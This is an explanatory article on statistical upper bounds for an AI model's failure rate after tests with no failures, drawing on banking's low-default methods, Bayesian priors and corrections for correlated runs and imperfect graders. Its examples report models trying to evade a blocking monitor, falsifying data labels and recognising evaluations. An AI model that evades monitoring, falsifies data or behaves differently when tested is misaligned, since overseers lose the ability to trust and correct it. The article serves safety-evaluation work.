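# Bounding an AI model's failure rate when tests show no failures, and what correlated failures among its copies do to the bound

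## What a test with no failures can show

AI developers test their models for harmful behaviour before release. They write a set of scenarios, run the model in each, and have a person or a second model check for the harmful behaviour, such as deleting a customer's data without permission. Each run is a trial, and each occurrence of the harmful behaviour is a failure. A test is clean if the testers record no failures.

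A model that shows no failures in a test may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for the test to have caught it. No number of clean trials can fully distinguish these possibilities. But given the number of clean trials and some assumptions about how the trials relate to one another, testers can calculate how high the failure rate could be before a record with no failures would be surprising. The calculation is short. Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions, especially the assumption that the trials are independent, because every trial runs the same model.

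Tests often show no failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, contains several such results. One test measured how often the model tried to get around a monitoring program that had just blocked its action. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of runs, and Astra tried in none. In simulated office work, Astra's rates of destroying data, disrupting services and weakening security were all 0.0%. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its caveats to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

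The office results also suggest that tests can miss rare failures even within a single setting. When OpenAI gave Astra a policy on when to stop and ask the user for confirmation, the rate for disrupting services was 0.3%, up from 0.0% without the policy. A policy of asking first is unlikely to cause disruption, so the true rate was probably small but above zero both times, and the runs without the policy happened to miss it.

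### Why zero is a bad estimate

Dividing failures by trials estimates a failure rate tolerably well when there are, say, 30 failures in 1,000 trials, but it works poorly when there are none. The estimate is then zero whether there were ten trials or ten thousand, although the longer record is far better evidence. Because a failure rate can't be below zero, any error in this estimate means the model fails more often than estimated.

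Results in the Astra report show how easily a test can find no failures in a model that sometimes fails. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000, or about once in 600. At that rate, if Apollo had given Astra only 100 independent runs, the chance of seeing no falsification would have been about 84%.

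Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, extra training to write a piece of security code properly. Two thousand runs of the original model typically produced no failures, and neither did two thousand runs of the retrained one. From those runs, the researchers could not tell how rare failures were in either version or whether the extra training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to find that it had.

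A single prompt can also pass a short test and fail a longer one. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a Qwen model gave no unsafe answer to 4,923 prompts from *AIRBench*, a set of safety prompts, in five attempts each. With 150 attempts per prompt, 790 of them, or 16%, produced at least one unsafe answer. For a second model, Gemma, the share was 3.8%. The overall proportion of unsafe answers hardly changed, but the longer test showed that many prompts with no failures in the short test had a small chance of failure.

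A small failure rate matters more the more often people use the model. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses, on average, will get through a test of 1,000 independent trials without a failure about 99 times in 100. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explains, so over a million uses this model would fail about ten times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) pointed out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, the model would fail about 10,000 times, even if nothing about it had changed since the test.

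A clean test can still be good evidence against common failures, but it is next to no evidence about rare ones. The number of trials largely determines how common a failure must be for a clean test to be good evidence against it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. Between 1% and 0.5%, the clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. Between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. At one in 100,000, the shift is too small to matter.

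### How banks met the same problem

Other fields faced this problem long before AI developers did. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They reminded them that a complication absent from a series can still happen, and gave a simple formula for the highest risk compatible with the record. But banking is the field that developed regulations and a technical literature on the problem, including methods for cases that are not independent.

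A bank needs a probability of default for each borrower, which is the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. Under Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, many banks could use their own estimates to work out how much capital to hold. For some kinds of lending, they had almost no defaults to estimate from. Governments and other banks rarely default, and specialised lending involves so few borrowers that years can pass without a loss. Bankers call such a set of loans a low-default portfolio. If a bank took an observed default rate of zero literally, it would conclude that the loans carried no risk and needed no capital behind them.

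The Basel Committee, which wrote the agreement, had foreseen in general terms that data might be limited. It required banks to add "a margin of conservatism that is related to the likely range of errors", with a larger margin for poorer data. The paragraph containing this requirement, quoted in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011), gives no method for calculating the margin. The industry had enough questions and concerns about low-default portfolios that the committee answered them in a newsletter, *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005).

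Many banks relied on judgement, matching their own grades of borrower to the scales of outside rating agencies. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, first posted in 2004, Pluto and Tasche (2005) thought this left the absolute default probabilities without a statistical basis. A bank could believe that grade A was safer than grade B without knowing how safe either was. They proposed using an upper confidence bound as the estimate. This is the highest default rate at which a record with as few defaults as the observed one would still have at least a stated probability, such as 5% for a 95% bound. In their example of 800 borrowers with no defaults in a year, the 95% bound is 0.37% if defaults are independent. The bound depends heavily on the chosen confidence level, and at 50% the same record gives 0.09%.

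The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, made the idea a requirement. The text of this former rule is still in the online rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which later took over bank supervision. The rule applied when a firm had seen 20 defaults or fewer and could not get reliable estimates from outside data. The firm then had to estimate the probability of default from the upper bound of a confidence interval, using a technique that accounted for interdependence both between the defaults of individual borrowers and between default rates in different years.

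According to Tasche, practitioners seem to use the Pluto and Tasche method widely, but critics find it too conservative and too dependent on settings the user must choose. The objection that it is too conservative does not carry over to AI. A bank uses the bound in its formulas in place of an average default rate, and Pluto and Tasche themselves argued for moderate confidence levels for this purpose. Someone judging whether a model is safe to release usually wants an upper limit that the true failure rate won't exceed, and would rather set it too high than too low.

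### Why copies of one model may fail together

The demand about interdependence matters more for AI than it did for banks. Two trials are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the other, as with rolls of a die. Loans are not independent, because borrowers share an economy, and a recession raises the chance of default for all of them in the same year. Such a shared influence is called a common factor. Pluto and Tasche allowed for one by using the Vasicek model, a standard tool of credit risk.

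Copies of an AI model have more in common than borrowers, who are different people and companies. When many people use a model at once, its operator runs many copies of it, all with the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds. Copies doing the same job usually also have the same standing instructions. They differ in the requests they receive and in some randomness in how the model chooses its words. Any flaw in the weights is in every copy, and whatever triggers it in one may trigger it in the rest. For example, thousands of copies might read a misleading instruction on a popular website on the same afternoon, or an update might change the behaviour of a tool they all rely on.

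The trials in a test can also share a common factor. Kaur considers a model that works out that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the test. All the trials then reflect that policy, so together they provide no more evidence about the model's safety than the policy itself does. This is a realistic possibility, since Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of the samples Apollo took at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

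Because copies can fail from a shared cause, the average failure rate doesn't determine how many copies could fail at once. Suppose two models each run as 1,000 copies that do one task a day, and each has an average failure rate of one in 1,000. Copies of the first model fail independently, so about one fails each day. Copies of the second all fail together on one day in 1,000 and work correctly on the rest. Over a long period, the two models produce about the same number of failures. But an operator who can handle one failure a day may be unable to handle 1,000 on the same day, particularly if the copies were meant to check each other's work.

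The two models also differ in how likely they are to pass a test. If each runs 1,000 trials on a day picked at random, the first has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the second has a 99.9% chance. The more dangerous model almost always passes because the 1,000 trials sample only one day.

Banks have to separate a similar pair of questions, how often borrowers default on average and how many could default together in a bad year. Basel II's capital formula allows for a bad year in which a common factor makes many borrowers default together, but this buffer does not correct an average default probability that the bank has set too low. Pluto and Tasche called it misleading to conclude that, because the formula includes the buffer, a low confidence level is enough when estimating that probability.

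### A running example

Suppose a developer writes 300 distinct scenarios and runs its model ten times in each. The checks find no failures in the 3,000 trials. What can the developer claim about the failure rate?

A test with no failures cannot show that the failure rate is zero. If all 3,000 trials are independent, the checks would have caught every failure, and the scenarios resemble real use, the 95% upper confidence bound is about one in 1,000. That would still allow about 1,000 failures over a million uses. Each of the three conditions is open to doubt. Ten runs of one scenario may provide much less evidence than runs of ten different scenarios, since a model that handles a situation well once will probably do so again. A grader may have missed a failure. All 3,000 trials may also have had something in common, such as the week in which they ran or the model recognizing that it was being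 tested, that will not be true in real use. Correcting for these problems changes the bound, usually by raising it.

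## Computing the bound when trials are independent

The figure of one in 1,000 for the running example comes from an equation that assumes the trials are independent, the checks catch every failure, and every trial has the same failure probability, p.

Equal probabilities are the least worrying of these assumptions. Some scenarios are more likely than others to make a model fail, just as some borrowers are more likely than others to default. But Tasche notes that when a bank has many borrowers and each is unlikely to default, the distribution of the number of defaults is the same whether or not they are all equally risky. By the same reasoning, p can stand for the average failure probability across scenarios.

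### From a clean record to a bound

One trial avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. If a model fails once in 1,000 trials on average, a test of 300 trials will be clean about 74% of the time. If it fails once in 100, the test will be clean only about 5% of the time. The upper confidence bound at confidence level γ is the failure rate at which the probability of a clean test has dropped to 1 − γ:

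(1 − p)^n = 1 − γ

Solving for p gives the bound:

p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n)

For 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Pluto and Tasche get the same number for 300 borrowers with no defaults. For the 3,000 clean trials in the running example, the bound is 0.10%.

A 95% bound can be approximated as 3/n, a formula called the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. It slightly overestimates the bound. For 20 trials with no failures, it gives 15% when the exact bound is 13.9%, but for 300 the two differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

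The equation also gives the number of clean trials a developer needs for a given bound. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, lists 29 trials for a 95% bound below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%. The running example has five more trials than the last of these requires. Kaur also gets 299 when calculating how many prompts a test needs so that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials, so a bound of one in a million would take almost three million.

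### What 95% confidence means

The calculation behind a 95% bound starts from an assumed failure rate and gives the probability of seeing no failures in the test. Working out the probability of a failure rate from the test result would also require an assumption about which failure rates were likely before the test. A 95% bound of 0.1% therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

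The 95% means that if testers use the method many times, the bound will be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of tests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to software that detects AI-written text, to limit how often it flags human writing by mistake. The paper states that the guarantee concerns repeated independent audits of a fixed size. The guarantee doesn't give a probability for the error rate itself or predict that an audit will find no errors.

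The guarantee covers all tests together, so the bound can be wrong much more often among tests with no failures. Suppose every model that a laboratory tests fails on average once in 500 trials. About one model in 400 will get through 3,000 trials without a failure. For each of these the bound of 0.1% will be too low, so someone who sees only the tests with no failures will see only wrong bounds. The guarantee still holds, because nearly all the other tests record enough failures to push the bound above the true rate.

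If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 3/n bound implies, with 95% confidence, that the expected number of failures in another 3,000 trials is at most three. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that the actual number also varies by chance. They put the confidence that it will be at most three between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a rule of four instead. The 93.75% figure can be checked with a simple case. If a model fails four times in 6,000 trials, the chance that all four failures fall in the second half is about one in 16, or 6.25%, which is the difference between 93.75% and 100%.

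The developer must also choose the number of trials in advance. A developer who keeps testing until the results look good enough needs a sequential calculation, which accounts for repeated looks at the data.

### When there are a few failures

One failure doesn't make the method useless. The bound is then the failure rate at which a record this good or better would have probability 1 − γ. For k failures in n trials, that means adding up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures:

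Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 1 − γ, summing over i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. Statisticians call the solution the exact binomial bound, or the Clopper-Pearson bound. When k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, so the zero-failure formula is a special case.

Pluto and Tasche calculate a 95% bound of 0.99% when none of 300 borrowers default and 1.57% when one does. In the running example of 3,000 trials, one failure would raise the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, two to 0.21%, and three to 0.26%.

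As the number of failures grows, the bound gets proportionally closer to the observed rate. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates 90% bounds for a system that decides when a simpler model can take over from a complex one. One unsafe case in 300 gives a bound of 1.3%, about four times the observed rate. Twenty in 300 give a bound of 8.9%, a third above the observed 6.7%. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, an observed rate of 0.17%, which gives a 95% bound of about 0.25%.

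With one or more failures, there is usually no simple formula for p, but any spreadsheet can compute it. The bound is the γ-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which set the distribution's shape. A beta distribution is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, and a number drawn from it falls below the γ-quantile with probability γ. In Excel, the 95% bound for one failure in 3,000 trials is BETA.INV(0.95, 2, 2999).

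Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is a 97.5% bound that can be mistaken for a 95% one. For 60 clean runs of an AI agent, Srivastava gives a two-sided upper limit of 6.0%, whereas the one-sided 95% bound is 4.9%. The lower limit is zero after a clean test, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) switches to a one-sided bound when there are no harmful outputs.

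### Choosing the confidence level

The choice of 95% is a convention, and other levels give quite different bounds.

| Confidence level | Bound is roughly | 300 clean trials | 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7/n | 0.23% | 0.023% |
| 75% | 1.4/n | 0.46% | 0.046% |
| 90% | 2.3/n | 0.76% | 0.077% |
| 95% | 3.0/n | 0.99% | 0.100% |
| 99% | 4.6/n | 1.52% | 0.153% |
| 99.9% | 6.9/n | 2.28% | 0.230% |

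The confidence level determines the chance that a model whose true failure rate is exactly at the bound would show no failures in the test. That chance is 50% at 50% confidence and 1% at 99% confidence.

Banks have reasons to prefer lower confidence levels. In Tasche's example of 1,000 borrowers with one default, the bound is 0.47% at 95% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.17% at 50%. He finds the last two much more appropriate for pricing loans, though he acknowledges that such high chances of error would never be acceptable in a statistical test. Pluto and Tasche defend moderate levels by arguing that the usual alternative, averaging past default rates, is about as likely to give too low an estimate.

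Tasche also compares these bounds with Bayesian estimates, which average over all possible default rates and give more weight to those that fit both the record and an initial assumption about which rates are likely. In his examples with independent defaults, the estimates fall between the 50% and 75% bounds. After n trials with no failures, the estimate is close to 1/n, which is about the 63% bound. Tasche concludes that confidence levels between 50% and 75% are plausible for independent defaults.

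That argument is good for estimating an average. A lender wants its estimates to be about right over many loans, since it loses money on loans it prices too low and loses customers if it prices too high. Someone deciding whether to release a model instead compares the bound with a limit on the failure rate. At 50% confidence, they would let through half of the models whose failure rate was exactly at the limit, so levels of 95% or 99% suit this decision better.

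The tolerable failure rate matters at least as much as the confidence level. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports no false positives on 20 test components, giving a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the false positive rate. Because this was below the preset tolerance of 20%, the result was "SAFETY CONFIRMED". With a tolerance of 10%, the same data would not have confirmed safety. Srivastava therefore requires the evaluator to fix the tolerance before the test, and treats a claim as unresolved if the bound exceeds it. Otherwise a developer could see the bound first and then pick a tolerance just above it.

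Moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 54% more clean trials for the same bound, whereas lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many. But a higher confidence level protects only against luck in the sample. If there is a 5% chance that the grader can't recognise the failure at all, a 99.9% confidence bound gives a false impression of precision.

A higher confidence level is more clearly worthwhile when a developer reports many bounds at once. With separate 95% bounds for 20 kinds of harm, the chance that at least one is too low could be 64%, even if the errors are independent. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the developer can divide the 5% by 20 and use a 99.75% confidence level for each bound. After n trials with no failures, each bound is then about 6/n, instead of the 3/n given by the rule of three.

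### The Bayesian reading

To assign probabilities to possible failure rates, testers need a prior, a distribution that describes which rates they consider likely before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each rate p by the probability of the observed record at that rate, then rescales the result so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior, the distribution that describes which rates are likely after the test.

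Tasche, building on a comment by Dwyer, proved that the classical bound is exactly a quantile of the posterior when the prior density is 1/(1 − p). The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, and multiplying it by the prior density gives (1 − p)^(n − 1). After rescaling, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below p is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to γ gives the equation for the classical bound. Tasche's theorem also covers tests with k failures, where the posterior is the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

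Someone who accepts this prior can therefore conclude, after 3,000 clean trials, that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. The prior is strange, however, because its density rises without limit as p approaches 1, which treats failure rates near 100% as the most plausible. Its total probability is also infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper and accept it as long as the posterior is a proper distribution.

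The strangeness of Tasche's prior makes little difference in practice, because the test rules out high failure rates. Tasche compares his prior with a uniform one, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After a test with no failures, the posterior mean is 1/(n + 1) under his prior and 1/(n + 2) under the uniform one. In the running example, these are one in 3,001 and one in 3,002.

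### The dispute over priors

The close agreement between those two priors is reassuring, but other priors that statisticians regard as "uninformative" give different answers. The usual candidates are beta distributions with both parameters equal to some number a between 0 and 1. The uniform prior has a = 1. The Jeffreys prior, which follows from a general rule for constructing priors, has a = 1/2. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposed a = 1/3. For 3,000 clean trials they give these results:

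| Prior | Mean failure rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasche's, density 1/(1 − p) | 0.033% | 0.100% |
| Uniform (a = 1) | 0.033% | 0.100% |
| Jeffreys (a = 1/2) | 0.017% | 0.064% |
| Kerman's (a = 1/3) | 0.011% | 0.049% |

As *a* approaches zero, so do both the mean and the limit. More trials don't remove the disagreement between priors, because the figures they give all shrink at about the same rate. With Kerman's prior, the rule of three becomes a "rule of three halves" however many trials there are.

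The choice of prior is a problem only when the record is extreme. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, note that almost any prior will do for 40 successes in 75 trials, but that the analyst has to be very careful with 75 in 75. Kerman argues that a record with no failures contains no evidence that the failure rate is above zero, so all such evidence has to come from the prior. He regards the rule of three as a convention agreed in advance that can't be used to infer the true rate.

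Statisticians have not settled on a default prior. According to Kerman, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen's *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008) criticised priors with a parameter below 1 because the information in the prior affects the result too much. Their 2009 paper supports the uniform prior, partly because it agrees with the rule of three. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024), by the same three statisticians, returns to the older question of whether the prior should give some probability to a rate of exactly zero. This choice can matter more than everything else. If someone starts with even odds that the rate is exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly, 3,000 clean trials raise the probability of exactly zero to 99.97%, because most of the alternatives were high failure rates that the test easily ruled out.

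Winkler, Smith and Fryback go further in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), arguing that if supposedly neutral priors conflict, analysts should stop looking for a neutral one and use what they know. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Using a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, they get a posterior mean of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

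Winkler and colleagues also argue that a cautious bound can lead to a risky decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. To work out the chance that she was ill, her father had to estimate the test's false-positive rate from a record with no false positives. Her chance of having the disorder was a little under 2% using the rule-of-three limit for that rate, and about 5% using the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice. The rule-of-three limit gave a higher false-positive rate, which made the positive result easier to dismiss. Similarly, if an AI monitor had raised no false alarms in testing, using a cautious bound on its false-alarm rate could make it easier for the operator to dismiss an alarm in use. Winkler and colleagues conclude that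 analysts should be candid rather than conservative and report the whole posterior distribution.

The example of Casey is a good reason not to put a bound into a formula that needs an average. It is a weaker reason not to compare a bound with a limit on the failure rate, because in that comparison it is clear which direction is cautious.

The mean and 95% point may not fully determine an informative prior. Kerman fixed both, using a method similar to that of Winkler and colleagues, and found two beta distributions that fitted equally well. One carried as much weight as data from about 29 patients, and the other as much as data from about 157. After 167 patients with no reactions, the first would give a mean risk of 0.021% and the second 0.069%, so two analysts who agreed on the mean and the 95% point could still differ by a factor of three in their risk estimates.

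An AI developer also has an interest in the answer. With the contrast agent, most of the drop from 1.8% to 0.11% came from the belief that the new agent resembled the old one, not from the 167 patients. A developer could get a similarly favourable result by assuming that its new model was probably safe. Pluto and Tasche used only the default counts and the ranking of borrowers, because with so few defaults any further input would be mostly assumption. Anyone who knows the number of trials and failures can recompute the classical bound without trusting the developer's judgement. Some other approaches, such as conservative Bayesian inference, require less than a full prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking experts only whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible.

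The bound is the better headline figure for a release decision, with the numbers of trials and failures beside it so that others can apply their own priors. The posterior mean is better for estimating how many failures to prepare for. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives an expected 333 failures in a million uses, while the 95% bound allows for about 1,000.

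## Correcting the count for repeated runs, missed failures and retests

The forecasts of 333 and 1,000 failures both use n = 3,000, the number of times the developer ran its model. However, n should be the effective number of trials, which is the number of independent trials that would have the same chance of producing no failures as the actual test. This can be much smaller than the number of runs.

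The right n also depends on what the developer wants to bound. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions that could have been included. The same distinction applies to failures. If the developer only wants to bound the average failure rate across its own 300 scenarios, 3,000 is the right n and 0.10% is the right bound, even if some scenarios are much riskier than others. But users will bring situations that are not among the 300, and for those, running an old scenario a tenth time provides weaker evidence than testing a new one.

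### How much ten runs of one scenario count

The within-scenario failure correlation, r, is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. When failures are rare, r is roughly the chance that a second run fails given that the first one did. If r is 0, all scenarios are equally risky, and running one scenario ten times is as informative as running ten scenarios once each. If r is 1, the model either always fails in a scenario or never does, so repeat runs of a scenario add no information after the first.

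The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. In this model, each scenario has its own failure probability, these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and runs of one scenario are independent given its probability. Health researchers use the same model when they sample people in clusters such as villages. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation*, which applies it to tropical diseases, gives the average rate and the correlation as:

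p = α/(α + β) and r = 1/(α + β + 1)

Suppose i runs of a scenario have produced no failures. By Bayes' rule, the distribution for that scenario's failure probability now has parameters α and β + i, so the chance that the next run fails is:

α/(α + β + i) = p / (1 + i × r/(1 − r))

The chance that m runs are all clean is the product of one minus this quantity, for i from 0 to m − 1. When p is small, that product is close to one minus the sum of the quantities. An independent trial would add p to the sum, so m clean runs count as about this many independent trials:

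Σ 1 / (1 + i × r/(1 − r)), summing over i from 0 to m − 1

With r = 0.5, r/(1 − r) is 1, and ten runs of a scenario count as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 trials. By the tenth run, nine runs without a failure have cut the chance of one to a tenth of its initial value, so that run adds only a tenth of a trial. The 300 scenarios count as 879 trials, which gives a 95% bound of about 0.34%. The bound is 0.10% with r = 0 and 0.99% with r = 1, when each scenario counts as one trial.

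Repeating each scenario more times lowers the bound slowly. If r is 0.5, increasing the runs per scenario from ten to 150 lowers the bound only from 0.34% to 0.18%. Running 3,000 different scenarios once each would give a bound of 0.10%, whatever the value of r.

### Why the survey formula gives a higher bound

Survey statisticians often correct for clusters with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* defines it as the ratio of the variance under cluster sampling to the variance under simple random sampling. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an effective sample size. For m = 10 runs and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so they count as 1.82 trials and the bound is about 0.55%.

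| r | Ten runs count as | Beta-binomial bound | Design-effect bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 7.00 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 0.3 | 4.32 | 0.23% | 0.37% |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 0.34% | 0.55% |
| 0.8 | 1.63 | 0.61% | 0.82% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

The bounds differ because the design effect describes the variance of an estimated failure rate. Variance depends on squared deviations, so a scenario that fails ten times out of ten adds far more to it than one that fails only once. This difference is irrelevant when the record shows no failures, because a single failure in any scenario would have been enough to change that.

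The higher bound is still useful to someone who doubts the beta distribution, which assumes that many scenarios have small failure probabilities. If instead a few scenarios fail half the time and the rest never do, the correlation is again about 0.5, but ten runs count as only 2.0 trials and the bound is 0.50%. As long as failures are rare, the design-effect bound of 0.55% is high enough for any distribution with r = 0.5. The bound of 0.99% is high enough for any r, provided that the scenarios are independent, with no common factor affecting them all.

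### Where a value of r can come from

A test with no failures can't provide an estimate of r, because estimating r requires seeing whether failures cluster in a few scenarios or spread over many. A failure rate of zero fits the record perfectly whatever r is, so the value of r has to come from other data or from a prior.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and calculated the share of the variance in results that came from differences between questions. For yes-or-no outcomes, this share is r. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 and was lowest for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where the model succeeded only 6.6% of the time.

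Unsafe answers are a better proxy for harmful behaviour than task success, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* counts them. Gemma gave unsafe answers in 0.63% of runs. With five runs per prompt, 84 of 5,694 prompts (1.5%) produced at least one unsafe answer. Dividing 1.5% by 0.63% shows that the five runs were equivalent to about 2.3 independent trials. In a separate set of 150 runs per prompt, 290 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer, so the 150 runs were equivalent to only about eight independent trials. In the beta-binomial model, r is about 0.5 for the first result and about 0.4 for the second. The experiment used a low randomness setting, which probably made repeated answers more alike.

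A developer can do the same division with an earlier model that did fail on its scenarios. But the new model may have a different r, even if its average performance is similar. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, describes two sets of questions on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, and their performance varied less between questions.

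Some evaluators assume r = 0 for convenience. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* treats repeated runs as independent, but acknowledges that faults in the service running the model could correlate them, which would make its uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

### What hierarchical and mixed models add

The beta-binomial model has only two levels, runs and scenarios, but real tests often have more. The 5,694 prompts in the Gemma experiment, for example, share 314 labels for intent or category, about 18 prompts to a label. If the developer's 300 scenarios were really 30 stories with ten variants each, and r between variants of a story were 0.5, they would count as 88 trials under the same formula even if each variant ran only once, and the bound would be 3.4%.

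Hierarchical models handle several levels of grouping at once. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), groups runs by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain. It estimates how much the success rate varies at each level and pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. This "partial pooling" makes estimates more stable for groups with little data.

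In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The simple average over all the questions is about 78%, mainly because most of them were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. Similarly, if a developer tests 280 scenarios about office work and 20 about security, a single pooled bound probably gives little information about the failure rate on security.

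Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which give each question its own level of difficulty and estimate how widely difficulty varies. They fitted these models to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. NIST reports that this approach often gives more precise uncertainty estimates than simpler methods but requires more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check against the results.

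After a test with no failures, the developer can still fit a hierarchical model, but the data contain almost no information about how failure rates vary between scenarios, so the prior largely determines the estimate of that variation. The default prior may also be unsuitable. In the Claude example, it centres the success rate on 50%, and on the scale that the model uses, a rate of 0.1% is about six standard deviations from that centre. That prior is reasonable for a question-and-answer benchmark but would be a strange choice for a rare failure. Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating the prior openly and checking what data it predicts before the analysis, which would expose the problem.

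Hierarchical models are most useful here when the developer can include results from earlier AI models that sometimes failed. Those results can help estimate r if the developer assumes that the new model's failures cluster similarly.

### Failures that the grader misses

A test can also show no failures because the grader missed them. A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures it catches. If there are no false alarms, each run produces a recorded failure with probability s × p. The formula bounds this product, so the bound on p is the original bound divided by s. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the 0.99% bound becomes 1.24%.

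For repeated runs, dividing the bound by s is the cautious choice because it allows for a grader that misses the same scenarios every time. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.8, a grader that always misses the same fifth of failing scenarios would raise the 0.34% bound to 0.43%. Random misses would raise it only to 0.37%, because a scenario that fails several times gives the grader several chances to detect a failure. Consistent misses are plausible when the grader is a model, since it may repeatedly miss a particular kind of failure.

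False alarms complicate the calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship, where specificity is the share of harmless runs that the grader correctly leaves alone:

flagged rate = s × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relationship to turn a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. With s = 0.8 and no false alarms, a 1% limit on failures becomes a 0.8% limit on flags, and the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence rises from 299 to 373.

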